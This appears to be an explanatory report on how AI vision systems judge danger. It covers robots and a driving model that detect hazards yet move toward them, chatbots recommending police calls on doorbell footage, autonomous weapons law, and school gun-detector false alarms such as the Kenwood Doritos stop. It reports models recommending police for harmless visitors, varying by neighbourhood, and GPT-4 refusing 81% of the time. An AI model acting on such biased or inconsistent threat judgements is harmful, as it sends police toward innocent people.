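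Extra reasoning improved one model's performance on visual tasks only slightly. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model was right on every attempt at four versions of a question. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

None of this measures danger, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so 73% isn't the share of visual errors to expect from a security camera. But a model that can't follow an arrow across a picture may also misjudge which way a scooter is heading. Models sometimes make much cruder mistakes. In one that Luo and colleagues selected from their traffic clips, Gemini described an empty underground garage when the video showed a car driving towards the camera on the wrong side of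 the road.

### Robots that move towards the danger

A robot can also fail after seeing and judging, because its movements may not depend on what it saw or how it judged it. *Beyond Behaviour* tracked a measure of surprise inside three robot models across 1,506 videos of robots causing harm. It measured how unusual the change in a model's activations was from one sampled frame to the next, compared with changes in calm parts of the videos.

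This kind of surprise may have nothing to do with danger, since a falling mug changes the picture whether or not it hits anyone. The study therefore measured how much the objects moved, after subtracting the camera's own movement, and how much the picture changed in ways that movement doesn't explain, as when flames appear. It then compared frames close to the harm only with calm frames that had similar amounts of both. This comparison reduced the effect in the image and language parts to about a third of its original size. The parts that generate movements had responded less even before the frames were matched.

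To see what the robots would do, the study rebuilt the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simulator and examined each model's first movement. The models mostly moved towards the danger. The exception was X-VLA, which moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often on the videos from Pu and colleagues.

This may not be as bad as it sounds, because the models were told to complete the household task, and the harm often happens where the task is done. The study didn't run the same test on calm frames, so the grippers might have gone to the same spot even with no danger there.

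*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from a driving model, Alpamayo-1.5. It tested the model on pairs of simulated roads that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. A probe of the model's activations detected the obstacle almost without error (AUC 0.998), yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it. The plans depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of its recent movement changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.

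The model's written reasoning had little influence on its planned path either. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned path became 0.41 metres longer. The model could brake. When Cercola and colleagues gave the planning step the obstacle's exact position and steered the path away from it, without retraining, collisions in the plans fell to 14.5%.

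Retraining can also connect what a model detects to what it does. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a pavement robot's activations predicted approaching danger with about 74% accuracy, though the robot did nothing to avoid it. They trained the robot on pairs of scenes, one with a person and the other with an object in the person's place, and on frames labelled with what happened about a second later. Near-collisions fell from 2,460 to 334 in 4,902 test frames. Training on the pairs alone taught the robot to give people more room than objects, but near-collisions rose slightly, so the reduction depended on the labels about the future.

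### Which repair fits which failure

The studies disagree partly because they tested different hazards. Models usually see objects that are easy to name in a question, such as a red light or a detergent pod. They more often miss fine details, positions and brief movements. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a test of everyday safety, replacing pictures with captions helped little or not at all, apparently because the captions left out the small details that made a scene dangerous.

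Whether a model fails at seeing or at judging also depends on how strong it is. In *SafeGesture* (2026), GPT-4o recognised 98.4% of hand gestures but drew the right conclusion about safety in only 53.3% of cases. A weaker model, LLaVA-NeXT, misread the gesture itself about half the time. On first-person videos of staged incidents, Chen and colleagues found GPT-5 close to people at describing what happened (85.4 against 88.7 out of 100) but well behind them at reasoning about it (74.6 against 89.9). As models get better at seeing, more of their remaining errors will probably be errors of judgement. The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's strength, since the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored higher on Pu and colleagues' household videos than the 4-billion one.

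When a system fails to see correctly, sensible repairs are a closer camera, more frames per second or a better visual encoder. If the encoder has lost the difference between two scenes, no later correction can restore it. For the excavator, Zhou recommends letting a separate distance measurement control the model's alarm, or training the model on both safe and unsafe scenes that show worker and machine together. A robot that detects an obstacle but drives on needs a planner that has to take the obstacle into account.

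Anyone running a camera system can collect the model's wrong verdicts and ask it plain questions about the same pictures, which gives a first diagnosis without access to the model's internals. Asking such questions before every verdict might also prevent some misses, since the model mentioned the red light when the question named it. But someone would have to think of the right question first, and few people would ask whether the item on a child's saucer is a detergent pod.

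## Who decides what counts as a threat?

Everyone agrees that a detergent pod on a child's saucer is dangerous, so a model that calls the scene safe has made a mistake. A stranger waiting on a porch at night is harder to judge. Two neighbours can watch the same recording, agree about everything the stranger does, and still disagree about whether to call the police. Clearer footage wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they differ over how much suspicion justifies a call and how much the stranger's safety should count.

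Let *p* be the chance that the man is committing a crime, *M* the harm of staying silent if he is, and *F* the harm of calling the police if he isn't. Calling does less harm on average when

$$pM>(1-p)F,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose both neighbours put the chance of a burglary at 30%. One thinks a missed burglary is nine times as bad as a needless police visit, so her threshold for calling the police is 10% and she calls. The other worries about what armed officers might do to an innocent man and thinks the two harms are equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he doesn't call. Neither has misread the video. A camera system that recommends calling the police also needs a threshold, even if nobody at the company ever discussed what it should be.

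### The stranger on the porch

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested what three models of the time treated as a threat. They used 928 short videos from 2019 that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared publicly. Each video showed one person. Paid annotators sorted the videos into three harmless activities, such as waiting at the door, and three crimes: theft, breaking into a car and breaking into a home. About 39% showed a crime.

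The researchers gave the models up to ten frames from each video and told them only that an unfamiliar person was near someone's home. They asked whether a crime was happening and, in a separate request, whether to call the police. They made each request three times.

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Said to call the police | Said to call the police when there was no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
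| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's figures leave out its refusals. It refused to answer the police question 81% of the time, so its last two figures are based on far fewer videos than the others.

In one video, a visitor waits at a door. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening because the person was just reading some papers. But when asked about the police, it recommended calling them because the person might be stealing mail.

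Whether a crime is happening and whether to call the police are separate questions, and the answers don't always have to match. A resident might reasonably call about someone trying door handles before being sure of a crime, and Gemini gave an ambiguous answer to the first question about 90% of the time. But caution doesn't explain why Claude's recommendations depended so little on what people were doing. In neighbourhoods where most residents were white, Claude recommended calling the police for 47.9% of the crimes and 41.9% of the harmless visits. In the other neighbourhoods, the figures were 45.4% and 45.1%. With other factors held constant, Claude was less likely to recommend calling the police for a car break-in than for someone waiting at a door.

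Jain and colleagues doubt that residents would call the police about so many harmless visitors, but they didn't test this.

Two models gave different kinds of answer to the police question on 30% to 77% of the videos, depending on the pair. Each model usually repeated its answer when asked again, so the disagreement isn't mainly random. Anyone choosing between these models would also have been choosing a policy towards strangers that they couldn't read anywhere.

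### What the neighbourhood changed

The researchers matched each video to census data, which the models never received. They estimated the effect of the neighbourhood, controlling for the activity, the time of day, and the person's gender and skin tone. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more residents were white. The estimated difference between neighbourhoods with no white residents and those with only white residents was 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. Claude's difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

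In simple comparisons, no model's rate of recommending the police on harmless videos differed significantly between majority-white neighbourhoods and the rest. On videos of crimes, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white neighbourhoods (64.7% against 51.8%). Someone thinking first of the victim might say that Gemini protected households there better, while someone thinking first of the suspect might say that it sent the police there more readily.

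Dark skin didn't make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police. The researchers suspect this is because developers had paid so much attention to skin tone. A company that tested only for skin-tone bias would have missed the link with the neighbourhood. The models may have responded to houses, streets or something else in the frames, but the study doesn't show which.

Darkness had a larger effect than the neighbourhood. For the same activity, a video filmed at night was 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to produce a recommendation to call the police. Some of that difference may be sensible, since ordinary activities such as parcel delivery are rare in the middle of the night. We would also expect it from a model that had learned to use darkness as a shortcut for identifying threats.

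All three models are obsolete, so these rates can't be applied to current ones. Song, Han and Goodman's (2026) survey of earlier studies, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still lists the inconsistent use of social norms among the failings of language models and reports that slightly rewording a question can produce contradictory moral judgements. But it doesn't repeat the test with newer models.

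### Whom the law allows soldiers to attack

War is the hardest case because the response may be to kill. Detailed laws govern who is a legitimate target. The parties to a war must distinguish fighters from civilians and may not aim attacks at civilians. Soldiers may attack sleeping enemy soldiers, but not those who have surrendered or are out of action for another reason, such as wounds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

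The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published guidance in 2009 on what taking a direct part means. An act has to meet three conditions:

- It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
- It causes that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does.
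- Its purpose is to support one side in the war against the other.

A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly meets all three criteria, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port doesn't, because the harm is too many steps away. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if the attackers could have carried it out without one.

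A person's state of mind generally doesn't matter. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that soldiers can't reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. The third condition therefore concerns what the act is designed to do, whereas the police test includes apparent intent. Even a child, or a civilian whom fighters have forced to help, can lose protection. People who don't know what part they are playing, such as a driver unaware of a bomb in the vehicle, are an exception.

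If soldiers are in doubt, they must presume that the person is protected. How much doubt triggers this presumption depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to the troops or to protected people. The neighbours' formula uses much the same considerations, and neither it nor the guidance gives them numerical values.

Surrender also depends on what a person does. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, says the treaty rule protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". An ICRC commentary describes the usual signals on land, such as laying down weapons and raising one's hands, or coming out of shelter with a white flag.

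Lawyers disagree about parts of this. The 2009 guidance is the ICRC's recommended reading of the law, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the US Defense Department's manual. An engineer who wanted to build the law into a weapon would first have to choose which version to use.

### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre, who retold the story of the marines and the cardboard box, was an American soldier in Afghanistan before he became an analyst. His book *Army of None* begins with an incident there in 2004, according to Drone Wars' *Book review*, and he also described it in a talk, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was watching for Taliban fighters from a mountaintop near the Pakistani border, with so little cover that people in the nearby village knew the soldiers were there. A girl of five or six came out with a couple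 of goats and walked a long loop around the soldiers, looking at them. They later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio, and that she had been reporting on them. Some Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left.

After the gunfight, the soldiers discussed what to do if something similar happened again. They thought they might detain the person and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre argues that shooting her would have been wrong, even though the laws of war allowed it because she was scouting for the enemy. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with those laws would have killed her.

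The first part of this argument is plausible. Under the ICRC's guidance, passing on tactical information for an attack counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, and the girl's age alone wouldn't protect her. The exception for people unaware of their role might cover her, but it is reserved for extreme cases. A five-year-old could know that she was reporting on soldiers without understanding what would follow.

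The facts were also less certain at the time than they are in the story. If the soldiers recognised the radio only later, they saw just a child with goats who kept looking at them. A soldier or a machine should then have presumed that she was protected. A machine with better audio sensors might have identified the radio at once, which would have removed the doubt and put her in more danger.

Even then, the law wouldn't have required anyone to shoot. It permits attacks on certain people, and armies often give troops stricter rules. A machine that never fired at children wouldn't break the law by sparing her. Scharre's conclusion holds only if a programmer makes the machine attack everyone the law permits it to attack.

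The guidance goes further, saying that force must not exceed what is actually necessary. It gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who radios targeting information to an attacking air force. If the side under attack firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to capture the civilian without extra risk, and killing would then be unnecessary. Scharre's team had less control of its surroundings, but its plan for next time suggests that detaining her was possible. The experts disagreed sharply about whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they can, though none claimed that killing is lawful when there is plainly no military need for it.

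A machine following the law to the letter could have killed the girl, depending on its instructions and how the law is interpreted, but Scharre goes too far in saying that it would have. The example does show that a list of lawful targets isn't enough. The soldiers held back without any rule about small girls with goats, but a machine's designers would have had to write such a rule in advance or train the machine to reach the same judgement.

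### Frightened soldiers and fearless machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they needn't act out of fear or anger. Heller (2023) makes a detailed legal case for the same side in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, when real soldiers in danger are prone to bias, stress and error.

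Heller also thinks the law requires less insight into other minds than critics suppose. Identifying a uniform means recognising an object, and identifying surrender means recognising one of a few known actions. Some fighters fake surrender, but that has fooled people for centuries too. A machine could wait to see whether a man who seems to be surrendering reaches for his rifle, because it has no life of its own to protect. In the neighbours' formula, holding fire puts less at risk, so the machine can wait for more certainty before it shoots. That advantage shrinks if the machine is guarding soldiers, whose lives are still at risk while it waits.

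Heller's evidence that machines see well enough is much weaker. He cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with about 95% accuracy and a commercial detector that recognised certain weapons nearly as well. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, and detectors do much worse on postures and clothing unlike those in their training data. A surrendering man may be crawling, wounded or waving a shirt. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Heller quotes, adds that the signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit.

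Human Rights Watch proposed a hard case in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller answers that machines are well suited to telling toy guns from real ones, and that a machine could understand the mother's shouts even in a foreign language. But he concedes that if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear, a person would be better at recognising that the children are playing.

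Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, objected that a human should decide each time whether to use lethal force, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Heller replies that a machine only carries out targeting rules that people have given it, so people have still decided. This argument fits a machine that looks for a particular uniform better than one that learned from examples, because the makers of the second may not know what it reacts to. The doorbell models, for example, treated neighbourhoods differently although, as far as anyone knows, nobody programmed them to.

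The ICRC wants people to keep making this decision. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, states that the people who use a weapon are responsible for complying with the law, however sophisticated the weapon is. The ICRC (2026) recommends that a new treaty ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. In August 2026, its president and the UN secretary-general jointly called such targeting a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

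Scharre takes a position between the two sides. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that whether someone is holding a rifle or a rake is a question of fact, which machines could probably learn to answer better than people. Whether that person is a lawful target depends on earlier events and what is happening nearby, and he expects people will still be needed to make that judgment for some time.

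Researchers could test part of this dispute by giving soldiers and machines the same information and the same time to decide in staged scenes of surrender, play, scouting and attack. The soldiers would need to be under realistic stress, since Heller's argument rests on how people behave when they are afraid. The scenes would also need unfamiliar signals and opponents who try to fool both soldiers and machines. Heller's case would be much stronger if the machines wrongly attacked fewer people than the soldiers did without missing more real attackers, while the critics' case would be much stronger if the machines' mistakes fell mostly on children or the wounded, or if an enemy could trigger their attacks at will. Error counts alone might mislead, because every copy of a machine can share the same fault, whereas soldiers make different mistakes.

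No such result would answer Heyns's objection, which doesn't depend on the error rate. Heller himself says that such arguments can't be rebutted and people either accept their premises or don't.

### Testing when people disagree

A benchmark normally gives each case one correct answer. Suppose 98 of 100 people would call the police about one video and 55 of 100 would call about another. If the majority decides the label, both videos are labelled "call". A model then gets full marks for recommending a call in both cases, although 45 of the 100 people would not make the second call. It loses a mark if it answers, accurately, that people disagree about the second video.

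People disagree for different reasons, which need different remedies. Sometimes the facts are unclear. Jain and colleagues needed a third annotator for 40% of their videos because the first two disagreed about something visible, such as the activity or the person's skin tone. More footage might settle those cases. Sometimes the question is vague, as it was for the annotators who couldn't say whether a bursting whale needed an operator's attention. A clearer definition would help there. Even then, people may still disagree about norms, as those who rated the dashcam clips perhaps did.

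A better test would ask about these things separately. For the girl with the goats, it could ask whether she is using a radio, whether a stated version of the law permits an attack on her, and whether the soldiers should shoot. The first question has a correct answer. The second has one only after the testers choose a version of the law, and even then people may disagree about how to read it. For the third, the testers could report how many people gave each answer and how often the model's answer matched theirs, instead of marking the model right or wrong.

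Researchers should report who labeled their data. If only camera owners label the doorbell videos, a high score means the model agrees with camera owners. Couriers, who wait on strangers' porches every day, might set a much higher threshold for calling the police.

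## What has happened where AI watches for weapons in schools?

A school that connects its cameras to a gun detector has to decide who checks the alerts, who may call the police and how sure they must be first. Baltimore County, Maryland, faced these decisions in 2023, when it introduced Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert. The software searches images from the schools' existing cameras for people and for nearby objects that look like firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that if a possible weapon scores above a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images before anything goes to the school district.

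According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's own safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after football practice. Allen was eating Doritos. The district gives this timeline:

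| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two of the district's safety managers and a school-safety official from the police department review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

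The Banner, a local news organisation, described the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

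The original alert, for a possible gun in a picture, went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. Three people looked at the picture and ruled out a gun, and one of the department's officials helped to cancel the alert. But by the time the department sent armed officers, the warning had become a report of a person with a weapon.

Most of what is publicly known about the stop comes from a lawsuit summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). The students allege that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. They say officers ordered all four boys onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. After the searches found no weapons, one officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert." Another allegedly thanked the boys for not running away. The Banner had reported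 a year earlier that police drew guns on Allen, but the fuller account is still only the students' version.

The four students filed the suit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. According to *Omnilert*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, their main claims are that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, school officials had inadequate procedures, and Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the district from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

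Omnilert says its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for people to review. The district and the police have also defended the initial alert, while admitting problems with the cancellation. That part of the design did work, since the reviewers rejected the alert in two minutes. But the same design also sent the picture to a principal who had no role in the decision and could easily miss the outcome.

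The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same format, and training senior staff and police twice a year. Investigators had heard that principals received training before the system went live but couldn't verify it because the district supplied no attendance records. The district says it retrained all its administrators and police partners in November 2025.

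### A hand in the wrong position

The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, The Banner reports. That is more specific than most headlines, which said the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. An Omnilert spokesperson put more weight on the light on the bag and other problems with the image. Both explanations can be true, and Matthews reports that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties.

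If the hand mattered as much as the inspector general found, the software may have been using a shortcut. People holding pistols often hold their hands like this, so the position predicts a gun in training pictures, but people can hold a bag the same way. A security guard would also look at someone's hands, and when an object is small and blurred, the hands may be the best evidence in the picture. To test whether the software would have raised the alert without the bag, someone could erase the bag from the frames and run the software again, much as Vasileva erased road users from dashcam clips.

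Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general concluded that the system "did not show any bias", and The Banner explains that the software doesn't consider race or gender and focuses only on a moving object. That is a weak reason to rule out bias, because the doorbell models that Jain and colleagues tested never received census data, yet two of them treated neighbourhoods differently. A weapons detector could likewise make more mistakes about dark hands against dark clothes without being told anyone's race. One false alarm can't show whether the system is biased, but comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students could.

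Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questions whether the principal would have alerted the police if the boys had been white, which nobody could find out by testing the software.

### A clarinet held like a rifle

Seven weeks later, on 9 December 2025, police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school uses a detector from another company, ZeroEyes, whose trained employees check each image before an alert goes out. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), the alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

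The school locked down and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told him that the supposed rifle might be a band instrument. He found a student with a clarinet among the children hiding in the band room. The student was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day, and said he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* adds, from the police report, that he was also wearing a tactical vest.

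Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send the police than not. The district's superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. In a letter to families, the principal asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school.

Alaimo's answer makes sense only if the reviewers' job is to decide whether somebody should check. The alert was wrong about the object being a gun, but it is easier to defend as a judgement about whether to call the police, because a reviewer who sees even a small chance of a gunman in a school corridor has a strong reason to call. The costume and the pose would have worried many people.

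But the school had information that would have lowered that chance. Everyone there could know it was a dress-up day, while a reviewer at the company's headquarters would know only if somebody told them. The school could easily send the company a list of the week's plays, costume days and drills. The list wouldn't prove that the clarinet was harmless, since an attacker could also choose a dress-up day, but it would give the reviewer a reason to look at the picture again, which was apparently all the dispatchers needed to do.

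The Washington Post also mentions an earlier alert in 2023, when a high school in Clute, Texas, locked down after ZeroEyes falsely reported a person with a rifle.

### The gun that the cameras missed

In January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, then fatally shot himself. The school had Omnilert's detector, but it gave no warning of the gun. The Washington Post, citing CNN, reports that the student was too far from the cameras for the system to detect the gun.

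In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. Matthews reports that the main allegations are that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots, and that Omnilert hadn't adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit what it can find. No court has established these allegations.

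If CNN's explanation is right, the system failed because the cameras didn't show the gun clearly enough, not because it misjudged a clear image. Even a well-trained detector may be unable to recognise a handgun that covers only a few pixels. More or closer cameras might have helped. A lower alert threshold might have produced many more alerts like the one at Kenwood without detecting this gun. Even perfect cameras would miss a pistol in a pocket or rucksack until someone drew it, and the warning might then come only seconds before the first shot.

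### Looking for guns without cameras

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried Wi-AI, a system made by CurvePoint to find weapons that cameras can't see. It uses small sensors near the school's entrances. People and the things they carry change how Wi-Fi radio waves travel through a room, and the software looks for changes that it associates with a weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system often confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, even after months of testing at the school.

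The school has now switched off Wi-AI. The hope had been for 95% accuracy, which could have made it the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges". The school will get its money back. The report has no mention of anyone calling armed police to a student over a water bottle, so the school appears to have learned about the detector's weaknesses with much less harm than Kenwood did.

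Even 95% accuracy would have been a poor target. Suppose 1,500 students arrive one morning, all unarmed. A detector that is right about 95% of them raises 75 false alarms. A detector that never raises an alarm is right about all 1,500, and it would still score almost 100% over a year in which one student brought a gun. When nearly everybody is harmless, overall accuracy doesn't show how many false alarms a detector raises or what share of weapons it finds, so a school needs both of those figures.

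High schools in Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, use walk-in scanners from a company called Evolv. WCBM reports that in a pilot the scanners processed about 14,000 entries each morning and gave an alert for about 30%, or roughly 4,200. Most of the alerts were for harmless things such as a glasses case or a laptop. If staff respond by looking in a bag, each false alert takes a minute or so of the student's time, but the same number of alerts would be intolerable if each one brought the police.

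### What Baltimore County's figures count

According to the inspector general's report, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged across Baltimore County. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

For every 10,000 objects flagged, then, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required the police. This assumes that the two percentages cover the same period, but only a very large error would change the general picture.

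The district's staff have received thousands of these alerts. If the total were 4,000 over the two years, the software would have flagged about 100,000 objects, or 137 a day, and five or six a day would have reached the district. Fewer than 40 in the two years would have required the police. A safety office could manage to look at that many pictures, but staff would cancel about a hundred alerts or more for each one they validated.

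The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. The inspector general's figures don't support that, for several reasons:

- Some alerts were for replica weapons. A detector that flags a convincing toy pistol has made an understandable mistake, or none at all if the school also wants to know about replicas.
- Some objects deserved a closer look from staff even though nobody needed to call the police.
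- A detector could be right about a real gun that needs no police response, such as one that a police officer is carrying.

The figures could also make the system look better than it is. An alert that required the police might still have involved no gun. And a percentage of alerts can't show how many guns the software missed, because a missed gun produces no alert. At Antioch, every alert from the same company's detector could have been correct that morning, and it would still have missed the gun.

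The figures measure how much sorting people have to do before an alert is useful. At the first stage, fewer than 0.04% of the flags led to a justified call to the police. Among the alerts that reached the district, the share was up to 25 times higher. This is a real improvement only if the monitoring service didn't discard any flags that showed real guns.

### Why most alerts are false when guns are rare

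A large proportion of false alerts doesn't have to mean that the detector is bad. Let *N* be the number of harmless objects that a district's cameras record in a year, *f* the chance that the software raises a false alarm over any one of them, *G* the number of guns and *r* the share of guns that it finds. The precision is then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{G\,r}{G\,r+N\,f}$$

Take an invented district whose cameras record 10 million objects a day. Its detector is excellent and raises only one false alarm per million harmless objects. One real gun appears each year, and the detector has a 90% chance of finding it. There will be 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, against an average of 0.9 correct warnings:

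$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.9}{0.9+3{,}650}\approx 0.00025$$

About one in 4,000 of the alerts (0.025%) is correct. The staff would see ten false alarms a day and a real gun about once every thirteen months.

The table shows what different improvements would do for this district.

| Detector and review | False alarms a year | Real guns found a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3,650 | 0.9 | 0.025% |
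| Detector finds every gun | 3,650 | 1.0 | 0.027% |
| Detector raises a tenth as many false alarms | 365 | 0.9 | 0.25% |
| Reviewers reject 96% of false alarms and no guns | 146 | 0.9 | 0.61% |
| A tenth as many false alarms, plus the same review | 14.6 | 0.9 | 5.8% |

Finding every gun matters enormously to the students but barely changes the precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct without review, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per four billion objects.

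The model simplifies how cameras work. A real camera records the same chair thousands of times, and a detector that mistakes one chair leg for a rifle may do so every afternoon when sunlight hits it. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and a school can prevent some of them by moving a chair. The number of guns also varies widely between districts, but most alerts would be correct only if a district had thousands of guns a year or a far better detector than the one in the model.

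According to the students at Kenwood, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that were a true probability, nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. Fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required the police, so this seems very unlikely unless most alerts had much lower scores. A principal who reads "90%" on a phone will still probably take it as the chance that a student is armed.

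### What people add by checking

Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out nearly all of Baltimore County's flags. Without that filtering, the district's staff would have had 25 times as many to examine. Some of it may have been automatic, because only alerts above the threshold go to the monitoring staff. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers then caught the mistake within two minutes. Both are good evidence that checking helps with false alarms.

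Reviewers can't catch a gun that the software never flagged, because they never receive a picture of it. If the detector finds a share *r* of the guns and reviewers pass on a share *h* of those, the whole system reports a share *rh*, which can never be more than *r*. The invented detector finds 90% of guns, so reviewers who recognise 95% of those would lower the share reported to 85.5%. Stricter reviewers spare more students a visit from the police, but may also dismiss the year's only real alert.

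Reviewers also have reasons to let doubtful alerts through. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a person who hears from a computer that there's a gun, and that seconds may be critical, "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon". ZeroEyes treats this as the right policy. Alaimo said that school officials and police chiefs want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". He also said that the company's reviewers have military or police experience and are very good at identifying guns, but their skill makes little difference when they are told to pass on anything doubtful.

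That policy would be easier to justify if the next person to receive an alert treated it as doubtful. But each person can reasonably assume that somebody else has checked or will check. At Kenwood, according to the students' lawyers, Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the picture, and the principal later sent a screenshot of it to the resource officer without verifying that the alert was still active. The officer passed it to the police. Several people at a school can therefore review an alert and still add very little independent judgement.

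The opposite danger is that people stop taking alerts seriously. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of "alarm fatigue" after the clarinet incident. Somebody who has cancelled 4,000 alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. The principal's call at Kenwood was a harmful mistake, but ignoring an alert on the day a student brought a gun would be a worse one.

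It is hard to tell from these incidents whether a person would judge the same image better than the software. People disagreed about the Kenwood picture. Omnilert's staff forwarded it, three officials cancelled the alert, and the principal enlarged the picture and reported it. When the police showed it to Allen, he didn't think his bag looked like a gun. At Lawton Chiles, trained reviewers forwarded a picture in which dispatchers then recognised a possible instrument.

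These people weren't all answering the same question, so their disagreement doesn't fairly measure how well they see. Omnilert's staff only had to decide whether the district should look, while the district had to decide whether to call the police. The dispatchers had more time and perhaps more footage. Everyone also knew software had already flagged the image, which could have influenced them. To compare people with the detector, someone would have to show them the same frames without the alert, mixed with pictures of real guns.

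The filtering figure shows that people have some advantage over the software, because they can dismiss most of the objects it flags. But the comparison favours people, because they receive the pictures on which the software is most likely to be wrong. People couldn't do the software's part of the work, because no district could pay enough guards to watch every camera. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's schools.

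The students' lawyers suggest changes that address the failures at Kenwood. Dispatch systems would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers would be told when a call had started with an AI alert. These changes don't require a better detector, and together with a rule that only the safety office may report an alert, they would probably have kept the police away from Kenwood that evening.

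### The case for installing them

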